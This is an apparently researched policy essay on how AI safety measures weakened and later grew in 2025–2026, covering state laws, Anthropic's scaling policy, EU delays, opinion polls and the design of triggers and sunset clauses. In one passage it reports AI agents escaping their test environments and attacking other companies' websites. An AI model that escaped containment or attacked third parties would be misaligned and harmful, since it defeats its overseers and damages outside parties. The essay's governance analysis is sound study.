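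New York went ahead too, but with a weaker law than its legislators had first passed. The RAISE Act they approved in June 2025 set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fines are now $1 million and $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Hochul said she wanted a common standard for two big technology states, and AI companies had lobbied against the original bill. California's choice of a lighter law explains the result well enough, but disappointment with GPT-5 could also have helped the companies' lobbying, since this is one of the few cases where the weakening came entirely after the model's release.

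The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Its heaviest duties, registering with the state and publishing a safety framework, apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so voters may never hear about a near miss that a developer reported.

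New York has also been hiring people to enforce the law. Its new oversight office made its first full-time appointment in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November the state's attorney general created a separate AI enforcement unit (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Illinois has passed a similar law that takes effect in 2027. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, which usually favours free markets, John Bailey calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

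Colorado did narrow its law. In 2024 the state passed the first broad American law on "high-risk" AI, meant to stop systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. Industry criticised it heavily, and the state postponed it. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it and the Justice Department joined the case, the first time the federal government had challenged a state AI law in court. The department argued that requiring companies to prevent unequal outcomes would in effect force them to consider race and sex, which it thought unconstitutional. In May Colorado replaced the 2024 law with one that requires companies to tell people when an automated system helped to make an important decision about them.

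Colorado's AI law, the only state law Trump named in his order, is also the one that legislators cut back most. It had nothing to do with superintelligence. The case for requiring a bank's software to treat loan applicants fairly hardly depends on whether AGI arrives in 2027 or 2040. Colorado's retreat is good evidence that federal pressure and compliance costs can weaken an AI law, but it provides no evidence about the effect of missed forecasts.

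Congress could still override the state laws. The draft House bill would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, federal law would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. If the bill passed, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could lose much of their force because companies prefer one set of rules, even though more people are worried about AI than before.

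### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most important safety measure to weaken was probably Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023. Under the first version, the company would pause if a model was about to reach a dangerous level of capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 24 February 2026, contains no such promise. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and much of what was in the first group is now in the second. For example, protecting its models against theft by foreign governments is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic still promises to maintain its existing protections against people who want help with chemical and biological weapons.

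In the post introducing the new version, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that it was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had gained little attention in Washington. Third, the strictest safeguards were too hard for one company to put in place alone. RAND researchers had described the highest level of security, which protects against the most capable state attackers, as currently impossible.

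A collective action problem underlies these developments. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this had not yet happened. In August 2025, Sacks had celebrated the close competition between developers as proof that the doomers were wrong. Six months later, that competition was Anthropic's main reason for giving up its promise to pause.

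None of this happened because AI arrived late. Anthropic described rapid advances over three years, and a promise to pause doesn't constrain a company until a model comes close to the threshold. The promise became harder to keep because AI was moving towards the levels that the company had described in 2023. A safeguard can therefore also weaken when the forecast behind it comes true, if the people who adopted it never expected to have to follow it alone.

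Anthropic did miss one political forecast. In 2023 it had hoped that by the time models reached the higher levels, the world would clearly see the dangers and governments would coordinate the safeguards. It later wrote that this was proving to be a long-term project. Disappointment with GPT-5 could have affected Anthropic's policy indirectly, by making officials less worried. But Washington had turned towards competitiveness by January 2025, months before GPT-5 was released.

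A company has reason to blame its rivals and the government for a decision that also helps its business. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, do not have that interest, and in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* they largely accept the argument about collective action. They add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so would trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

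The promise was also weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic began to retreat from the promise in October 2024, ten months before GPT-5, when the second version widened this exception. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

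Williams and Freund were at first negative about version 3.0 but became more positive. They thought Anthropic had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that it was better to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would break. They also liked the new requirements that Anthropic publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and set public but nonbinding safety goals. Their main worries were that Anthropic was now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, that other companies would weaken their own policies without becoming more transparent, and that Anthropic would largely be assessing itself.

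The new version also replaced two thresholds for automated AI research with one. Under the old policy, an AI that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic would have obliged the company to explain in detail how it had made the risks acceptable. The threshold is now an AI that could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In a securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research because of what it expected from future models. Once the threshold is met, version 3.0 calls for ambitious security projects, thorough records of AI development and an outside review, but not a pause.

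### Europe's delay and the end of Superalignment

The European Union has postponed part of its AI Act, a broad law adopted in 2024. The duties for high-risk AI, such as systems that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, were due to apply in August 2026. In June 2026, the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to its digital laws, which moved most of these duties to December 2027. For AI built into products that already need safety approval, they apply from August 2028.

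The European Commission's main reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow to show compliance were far behind schedule. It also wanted to cut costs for European business. In early July 2025, a month before GPT-5's release, more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the Commission refused. It had changed its mind by November, and that timing makes it a little harder to rule out GPT-5 as an influence.

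Which duties European officials postponed is better evidence of their beliefs about AI risk than the dates are. The Omnibus postponed the AI Act's rules about recruitment and credit, for which the standards were missing. It left in place the rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, which cover risks such as loss of control and had started to apply in August 2025. If officials had stopped believing in dangerous AI, those would have been the natural rules to postpone.

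OpenAI's Superalignment team is the clearest case of a safety measure with a deadline. OpenAI set it up in July 2023, when the company thought superintelligent AI could arrive within the decade. It gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of controlling such AI, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had already secured. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

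The team's four years would have ended in July 2027, but it closed less than a quarter of the way through, before any forecast could be proved wrong. OpenAI said it was spreading the work across its other research groups. Leike said that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He was leaving after a disagreement and gave only his side, but a conflict over scarce computing power is a plausible cause of the closure in a company with a fast-growing business. Short timelines did not protect the team and may even have added to the pressure to use the computers for the next product.

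### What grew in 2026

A year after the disappointment, governments and companies were adding safeguards, citing mainly a series of incidents. In the summer of 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' websites. In early September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning that AI could "kill all humans", and former colleagues quickly agreed. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, then called for a slowdown, and several other industry leaders endorsed it.

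Newsom responded by telling state agencies to work out how to require outside evaluators at AI companies and a "kill switch" for emergencies, which had been part of the bill he vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In November, the agencies recommended mandatory state safety standards, independent testing throughout training and release, and the power to shut down a dangerous model at once. They also wanted the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successors without human input. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents and the companies' push to automate AI research as the reasons for acting.

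These are still recommendations. Newsom leaves office in January, and his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). California has also passed SB 813, which sets up independent bodies to verify the safety of AI systems from 1 January, but the California State Senate describes the scheme as voluntary.

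Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to outside scrutiny. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, the evaluator that measured Anthropic's research speed-up, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. It can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which test or study AI models. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

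Embedded evaluators partly address Williams and Freund's complaint that Anthropic would be judging its own work. The evaluators can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but they can't stop its release, so they don't replace the promise to pause. Both the use of evaluators and the promise to pause are also voluntary.

Congress has gone further than in any earlier year, at least in proposals. Each of the three proposals that Hashim and colleagues describe would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models.

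| Proposal | Main difference from the others |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | the government must approve an advanced model before its release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

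None of the three is law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, so even if Congress passed it in early 2027, much of it would not begin until the second half of 2028. By then, several of the best-known forecast dates will have passed. If those years are uneventful, opponents will be able to attack the act before it has done anything, much as opponents of the Affordable Care Act attacked that law before its main benefits began.

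The incidents probably explain this growth better than the forecasts do. Newsom issued his order within weeks of the hackings, while the forecasters didn't return to 2027 until November. The experiments on near misses also suggest that people take more care when it is obvious that disaster almost happened. But there were political motives too. Newsom used his announcement to attack Trump for leaving AI companies to police themselves, and he issued the order less than two months before national elections in which data centres had become an issue. The worry about AI improving itself is also partly a forecast, so the effects of the incidents and the forecasts can't be fully separated.

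### Did the public stop worrying?

Americans were about as concerned about AI after GPT-5's release in August 2025 as before it, which suggests that GPT-5 did not persuade them that the danger was exaggerated. The best evidence is a question that the Pew Research Center asked in the same words before and after the release. In June 2025, 50% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) reports that the figures in Pew's 2026 survey were 52% and 9%, changes too small to mean much.

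On another repeated question, the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to nearly 40% in 2026, according to a Bentley University and Gallup poll reported by Semafor. Attitudes had been improving for two years before that (Gallup 2026). So Americans were becoming friendlier to AI while its advocates were making their boldest promises, and became more negative after the release that supposedly showed the fears were overblown. This is close to the opposite of what a cry-wolf effect would produce.

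A yearly survey could miss a dip in concern that lasted only a few months. One poll from the relevant period, described in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline* (2026), surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. They had mixed views of AI's risks and benefits, similar to those in 2022. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse of concern, but a comparison across three years is a poor measure of the change since July.

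By the autumn of 2026 most Americans wanted more caution about AI. In a September poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace was about right and 8% thought it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, with majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans agreeing.

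The parties differ more on how serious the danger is. In a YouGov poll, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026). The poll ran from 18 to 21 September, when the hackings were in the news, so it can't show how worried people had been a few months earlier.

Most of these questions also cover far more than catastrophe. In the Bentley and Gallup poll, nearly eight in ten people expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next decade. A lorry driver who fears losing work to AI has no reason to worry less because GPT-5 disappointed programmers. Public concern may have survived the disappointment mainly because it was never based on forecasts of AGI. That would be good for safety measures in general, but the smaller group who worried about superintelligence may or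 may not have lost interest. These polls can't settle that, because none of them included a question about superintelligence with the same wording before and after August 2025.

### Sorting the causes

Most of the pressure on these measures was already there before GPT-5.

| What weakened | Main reasons given | Pressure before GPT-5? |
|---|---|---|
| federal acceptance of state AI laws | conflicting rules, ideological bias, race with rivals | yes, from January 2025 |
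| Colorado's discrimination law | cost to business, constitutional objections | yes, from 2024 |
| fines in New York's RAISE Act | a common standard with California | yes, lobbying during the bill's passage |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | rivals, unclear thresholds, political climate | yes, wider exception from October 2024 |
| Europe's high-risk duties | late technical standards, cost | yes, companies' request in July 2025 |
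| OpenAI's Superalignment team | work moved to other groups; leaders complained of too little computing power | yes, dissolved in May 2024 |

A change of government best explains the federal order. Competition explains Anthropic's decision and probably OpenAI's, and late standards explain much of the European delay. Cost comes up in almost every case. No one who made these decisions gave a missed forecast as the reason, although Sacks and Krishnan had shown that officials were willing to cite one.

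Stated reasons aren't always the real ones. A politician who privately thought AGI was a fantasy might still prefer to talk about conflicting state laws, because that argument offends fewer people. The dates are stronger evidence, because a disappointment in August 2025 can't have caused a team's closure in 2024 or an order in January 2025. At most, it helped later decisions that already had powerful supporters. Research on older policies suggests that failed forecasts play the same role.

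This episode was also an easy test. The talk of a stall lasted perhaps half a year before strong new models ended it, which gave slow-moving legislatures little time to react. SB 53 was well on its way through the California legislature when GPT-5 came out, so Newsom's signature shows that a few disappointing weeks did not stop a nearly finished bill, though three disappointing years might have. Advocates could also still answer Sacks that nobody had promised AGI by August 2025, but many of them could not give a similar answer after an uneventful 2027.

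Lists of weakened measures may also miss some damage from 2025, because they wouldn't include measures that were never adopted or grants that were reduced before approval. A senator who was considering an AI safety bill in July 2025 might have read about GPT-5 and turned to something else, or a foundation might have approved a smaller grant. Such cases could be found only by asking legislators and funders what they had planned before August and why they changed their minds.

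## Tying safeguards to conditions, permanent duties or review dates

If dangerous AI arrives later than forecast, what starts and ends a legal duty matters as much as what the duty requires. A law that requires safety tests until 2030 could expire before they are needed, while a law that requires the same tests once a model shows a specified ability, with no expiry date, would still apply.

### Dates, computing power and permanent duties

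A fixed date is the easiest rule to follow, because companies know when to comply and governments know when to have inspectors ready. But safeguards will start too late if the danger comes before the start date, and they will end too soon if the danger continues past the end date and a later legislature doesn't renew the law.

Some laws apply instead to any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations poses systemic risk, and New York's RAISE Act applies above 10²⁶. Developers know this figure before they train a model, and it is hard to dispute. But it is a poor measure of danger, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power a language model needs to reach a given level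 of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in a little over two years, and a small developer could then build a model with that ability without being covered by the New York law.

A compute threshold works less well the longer the danger takes to arrive. It would still cover the largest new models, but it would miss a growing number of small models that are dangerous and catch a growing number of large ones that are harmless. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in a 2024 paper on training compute thresholds that regulators should use computing power only as a first filter, to decide which models to examine more closely. Regulators can also update the threshold, as the European Commission can do for the EU's without reopening the whole AI Act.

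A permanent duty applies whenever dangerous AI arrives. Under the RAISE Act, for example, developers will have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whether it happens in 2027 or 2047. The duty will already be in force if dangerous AI comes early, and it requires little work in the meantime if it comes late, since a company with no incidents has nothing to report. However, somebody has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and by then the harm may be done. An office that receives few reports may also struggle to defend its budget.

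### If-then commitments

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, set out a more ambitious design in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A developer or government commits in advance to having certain protections in place if a model has a certain ability, and to delaying the model if the protections aren't ready. In one of Karnofsky's examples, the ability is walking a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and the protection is making sure that ordinary users can't easily get such help from the model. The commitment also needs a test that shows when a model has the ability and preferably gives some warning beforehand.

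People who disagree about timelines can agree to adopt safeguards once AI reaches a specified ability. Someone who expects that ability in 2045 gives up almost nothing by promising expensive protections for when it arrives, and someone who expects it next year gets the protections next year if they are right. If 2027 passes without it, that wouldn't discredit the commitment, which doesn't depend on when the ability arrives.

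Tying safeguards to conditions assumes that people can tell when a condition has been met. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the longest-running example, shows how hard that is. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would have liked. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the evaluator METR said it did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low.

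The definition of the threshold has caused as much trouble as the tests. Anthropic now asks whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that two years' worth happens in one. If models normally became nine times better a year, by a measure that combines computing power and efficiency, a doubled pace would make them 81 times better in a year. The company redefined this threshold in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July revision, it doesn't count if AI makes research much faster but something else, such as a shortage of chips, slows it down by the same amount, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. That is a sensible reading, but it means AI could take over most of the company's research without meeting this part of the threshold.

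Even a clear test can come too late. The first version of Anthropic's policy called for a safety margin, so that tests would give a warning while models still had to improve sixfold, by a similar measure, to become dangerous. If models improve ninefold a year, that margin gives about ten months to prepare. If they improve 81-fold a year, it gives about five, and a developer that needs a year to secure its computers against foreign spies would be too late in either case. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that its tests in one field had not been designed to establish the margin, and that nobody's techniques could predict it with confidence. The company then dropped the fixed figure.

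Protections are sometimes ready early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October 2026 the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological weapons, ahead of its January 2027 target. The system was one of the protections planned for the research threshold, and it was ready about five weeks before the company said it had met that threshold.

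The third weakness is that the company bound by a voluntary commitment can rewrite it. In 2023 Anthropic treated a model's ability to survive and copy itself without human help as a trigger for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 it turned this into a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level of danger before reaching the level below, so less had to be settled in advance. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed its next security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it brought that standard into force.

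Some of these changes were improvements. Testing every three months had forced staff to rush, for instance, and Anthropic publishes a log of changes so that outsiders can judge them. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a company moved a threshold because it learned something or because the threshold was getting close. Williams and Freund note that Karnofsky later joined Anthropic and led the February 2026 rewrite. That rewrite replaced what Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* called a binary trigger with more flexible responses. If the person who popularised if-then commitments found a strict one unworkable for a company acting alone, other companies probably will too. A legislature can write the trigger into law so that the company can't change it, but correcting a badly drafted threshold may then take years.

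### A threshold met by expectation

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market launch that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it was relying on "what we expect from future models" and its overall pace of progress, not on anything its current models had shown. Its policy allows this, because the company can meet the threshold by either observing or expecting a doubled pace of progress.

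*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards, and a week later it added that this had already happened. The announcement followed, one day after the company published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, but it was uncertain. That assessment is compatible with the announcement, which concerned where the company's research is heading rather than a single model.

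There is good reason to let a forecast trigger a safeguard. By the time test scores prove that the pace of progress has doubled, the research that doubled it is months old. Nobody can measure the pace of AI research precisely enough to settle a close case either, so a company that waited for proof could wait a long time. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR, which had seen the unredacted version, calculated 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

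But a trigger that a forecast can set off loses the main attraction of capability triggers, which was that they didn't depend on forecasts. Nobody outside Anthropic can check its forecast, either. The filing doesn't identify the models the company has in mind or give a date or the acceleration it expects, and Anthropic redacted its forecasts for future models from METR's assessment. Because the forecast has no date, no one can ever show that it was wrong, whereas *AI 2027* is exposed to ridicule by the year in its title.

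The company's motives are also open to question. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that an "intelligence explosion" is one of the promises of the AI boom, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.4 trillion. Investors may like to hear that a company's research is speeding itself up. But a company that misleads investors in a securities filing can end up in court, and Anthropic presented the acceleration partly as a danger, warning that people might lose the ability to understand and control parts of its work.

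Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to its plans for security projects, record-keeping and outside review, but not to a pause. AI will search the records for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. At the end of November the company went further than the policy requires. It postponed the main training of its next model until at least January over safety and security concerns, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and may lengthen the wait, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (The Straits Times, 2026). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's steps as a start towards a law that would include such speed limits.

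The waiting period works unusually well when dates are uncertain. Suppose each new model helps to build the next, and a new one appears every ten weeks. A two-week wait makes the cycle 20% longer. If AI improved fast enough to produce a new model every two weeks, the same wait would halve the pace. So the rule has little effect while progress is slow and slows development most when progress is rapid, which is the situation people fear, and nobody has to predict when that will happen.

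Anthropic's policy has no procedure for withdrawing the announcement if the expectation proves wrong. If the company's progress by the end of 2027 has been only 1.4 times the old pace, critics would call the announcement a false alarm, and the company might quietly drop the plans. It would do better to sort the plans by how burdensome they are. Good records and secure computers would still be worth having at that pace, but a long waiting period might not be.

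Anthropic would also have to explain why its forecast failed, and its own caution might be part of the reason. Postponing a model and waiting two weeks after each new one should slow progress, so a safeguard could make the forecast that justified it look wrong. Outsiders could only tell whether this had happened if they knew what the company had expected. Anthropic could give METR a sealed copy of its forecast now, including the expected pace and a date, for publication on that date. Its decision could also lapse after, say, 18 months unless measurements had confirmed the forecast or an outside evaluator agreed to an extension. A much shorter period would be a mistake because the measurements lag behind the research.

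### Do sunset clauses make legislators think again?

A sunset clause ends a measure on a set date unless legislators renew it, whereas a review clause leaves it in force during the re-examination. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that legislators should lean towards temporary laws when they respond to a newly recognised risk, because they will know more later and can correct a panicky first attempt. Temporary laws suit AI well, since a detailed rule about the models of 2024 may be useless by 2028, and a senator who doubts the danger may accept a four-year law but not a permanent one.

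Sunset clauses have sometimes forced a real debate. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave the security services new powers under the Patriot Act and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. It made 14 of them permanent in 2006. One of the other two allowed the government to demand business records, and officials secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013. When the provision came up for renewal in 2015, critics used the deadline to end the bulk collection, which they could hardly have done without the leak.

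Renewal can also become a routine that mostly benefits lobbyists. Congress created a temporary tax credit for research in 1981, then extended it more than a dozen times before making it permanent in 2015. Rebecca Kysar, a tax law scholar, has argued that expiring tax breaks suit politicians and lobbyists because each deadline gives them a reason to ask companies for donations and fees. The companies that want an AI safety law to lapse would have far more money to spend on a renewal fight than the people who want to keep it.

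From 1976 onwards, 36 American states passed sunset laws, under which agencies would close unless legislators renewed them. By 1990 about a third of these states had repealed or suspended the system, partly because the reviews took so much time and money, according to a survey by the political scientist Richard Kearney. Texas kept its system, gave it a permanent staff, and has abolished about 40 agencies. But in 2017, although nobody seriously wanted Texas to stop licensing doctors, the lieutenant governor held up a bill to renew the board that licenses them, in order to force a special session on unrelated subjects.

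A safeguard can expire even when nearly everyone wants to keep it. In 2006 Congress let the Department of Homeland Security require chemical plants to protect themselves against terrorists. The programme was initially limited to three years, but Congress kept extending it. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for another extension. One senator's objection prevented quick passage in the Senate, and the authority lapsed although no review had found that the danger was over. Officials could no longer enforce security rules at about 3,200 high-risk sites.

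What happens when legislators are deadlocked is the main difference between a sunset and a review. Suppose that every two years there is a 60% chance that they would vote to keep a law, a 10% chance that they would vote to repeal it and a 30% chance that they would fail to agree on anything. With a sunset clause, the law survives only if they vote to keep it, so its chance of lasting through three such decisions is 22%. With a review clause it survives unless they vote to repeal it, and the chance is 73%. (The percentages are invented, and in reality one vote would influence the next.)

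A sunset clause also means that a law can no longer survive through inattention, as many did in Freitas-Groff's research. That is acceptable for a measure that is expensive or gives officials dangerous powers, such as a pause in AI development or an emergency power to seize computers. For an inexpensive duty like incident reporting, a review makes more sense. Reviews can become routine too, but this is less likely if the reviewer is independent, has a budget and must answer questions set out in the original law. The 1976 swine flu programme had no such questions, so there was no agreed point at which to stop it.

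### One duty in three drafts

Suppose a legislature wants developers to test their most advanced models for the ability to attack a power grid without human help. Forecasters expect models to have this ability in 2029. The legislature has three drafts of the law, all taking effect on 1 January 2027. The first expires at the end of 2030. The second requires full tests only once a model shows warning signs. The third is permanent, with a review every two years.

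| Draft | Ability arrives early (2027) | On time (2029) | Late (2034) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expires at the end of 2030 | tests in force, but testers are new to the work | tests in force, renewal due within two years | no tests unless legislators renewed the law |
| Capability trigger | full tests if the warning signs are noticed | full tests, with some time to prepare | full tests if the warning signs are still the right ones |
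| Permanent, reviewed every two years | tests in force, but testers are new to the work | tests in force, with two years of practice | tests in force if the law survived three reviews |

The first draft does worst when the ability arrives later than forecast. Its supporters would have to ask for a renewal in 2030, after four years of tests that had found nothing, and opponents could quote the original forecast. If the ability arrived on time, the renewal would probably be easier, but a senator could still block it to win a concession on something else.

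The second draft is circular, because it requires testing only once a model proves dangerous, which nobody can establish without testing it. So it also needs a cheaper permanent duty, such as a quick screening of every large model, and whether the draft works depends on the quality of that screening. If developers screened their models every six months, an ability that appeared at a random moment would go unnoticed for three months on average. The draft does save money if dangerous AI arrives later than forecast. If full tests cost $20 million a year and screening costs $2 million, by the start of 2034 the second draft would have cost $14 million and the third $140 million. The real saving would be smaller, however, because expert testers can't be hired overnight, and after seven years without full tests there might be none left to hire.

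The third draft covers all three cases if it stays in force. Opponents could challenge it at its reviews in 2029, 2031 and 2033, but each time they would need a majority to repeal it. The reviewers could also reduce the cost of complying if the danger still looked distant, for example by requiring full tests of fewer models.

All three drafts take effect immediately, but real laws often don't. Most of the SAFE AI Act, now a draft in Congress, would start 18 months after passage, and the EU has moved most of its high-risk duties to December 2027. With an 18-month delay, none of the three drafts would require tests before July 2028, so all of them would fail if the ability arrived in 2027. People debating missed forecasts tend to overlook this problem because they focus on danger that comes late. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, the company would make as much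 progress during an 18-month delay as it used to make in three years.

Delays give companies time to hire testers and regulators time to write standards. But legislators can limit the risk of waiting by having the duty begin in July 2028 or when any developer's screening finds the warning signs, whichever comes first. Screening and incident reporting would have to start immediately, because otherwise nobody would know that the duty had started early. Developers would also need to have their full tests ready before July 2028, which some of them would resent if no warning signs appeared in 2027.

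## How to argue for a safeguard without relying on one date

Even a law with no expiry date needs supporters who can explain, after an uneventful 2027, why anyone should keep it. They can use several arguments that don't depend on a particular year. Each of these can fail too, but not just because a date has passed.

### When protection takes longer to build than the warning lasts

*The Doomers Feel Undeterred* introduces interviews with several researchers. One of them, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, compares superintelligent AI to an asteroid that will hit the Earth decades from now. Nobody would wait until the year before impact to start working on a way to deflect it. David Krueger similarly argues that governments should begin coordinating internationally even if the danger is a long way off, because coordination could take decades.

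This lead-time argument has four premises:

1. Dangerous AI could arrive before people finish building the protection, even if they start now.
2. By the time the danger is obvious, it will be too late to start.
3. Protection built now will still work on the AI that eventually arrives.
4. The cost of starting early is smaller than the expected cost of being unprepared.

Only the first premise is about timelines, and it doesn't depend on a particular year. In his March essay for Forethought, Toby Ord gave a median of 2038 for transformative AI, with an 80% interval from three years to 100 years away. On that forecast, a treaty that takes 12 years to negotiate would have an even chance of coming too late if diplomats started in 2026, and a safeguard that takes three years to build would have a 10% chance. An uneventful 2027 would hardly change these figures. But if everyone knew that dangerous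 AI could not arrive before 2070, they could safely wait until 2050 to start on a safeguard that takes 20 years to build.

Before ChatGPT, critics mostly attacked the first premise. Toner recalls that advocates of preparation thought very advanced AI might come within 10 or 20 years, while their opponents saw no sign that it would come within 30 and wanted to work on bias and surveillance instead. Many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, so the premise is much easier to defend.

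A reliable test that gave several years' notice would defeat the second premise, but Anthropic's trouble with its thresholds suggests that nobody has one. The third premise is the weakest. In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) discuss the worry that future AI, or the politics around it, will differ so much from today's that current work won't be relevant. They think few people hold this view deeply and that policy work may stay useful for longer than critics assume. How long it stays useful depends on the kind of work. Ord points out that large language models did not exist nine years before he wrote. A detailed technical rule from that time would therefore be of little use now. Trained inspectors and working relationships between governments should last better.

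### Insurance against a severe loss

Supporters of a safety measure can say that they never expected the disaster in any particular year, and that a modest chance of a severe loss was reason enough to act. Similarly, a homeowner who pays for fire insurance for 30 years and never has a fire doesn't accuse the insurer of raising a false alarm. Supporters can then use the cost-loss rule to judge whether the measure is worthwhile, provided that the probability is more than a guess, that the measure works, and that it doesn't create a comparable danger.

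A missed date lowers the probability of disaster but rarely brings it near zero. Evidence that the safeguard doesn't work would weaken the argument more, because a useless safeguard isn't worth adopting however likely the disaster is. The comparison with fire insurance also makes the case for AI safety measures look stronger than it is, because insurers can estimate risk from records of thousands of fires, and there are no records of catastrophes caused by superhuman AI.

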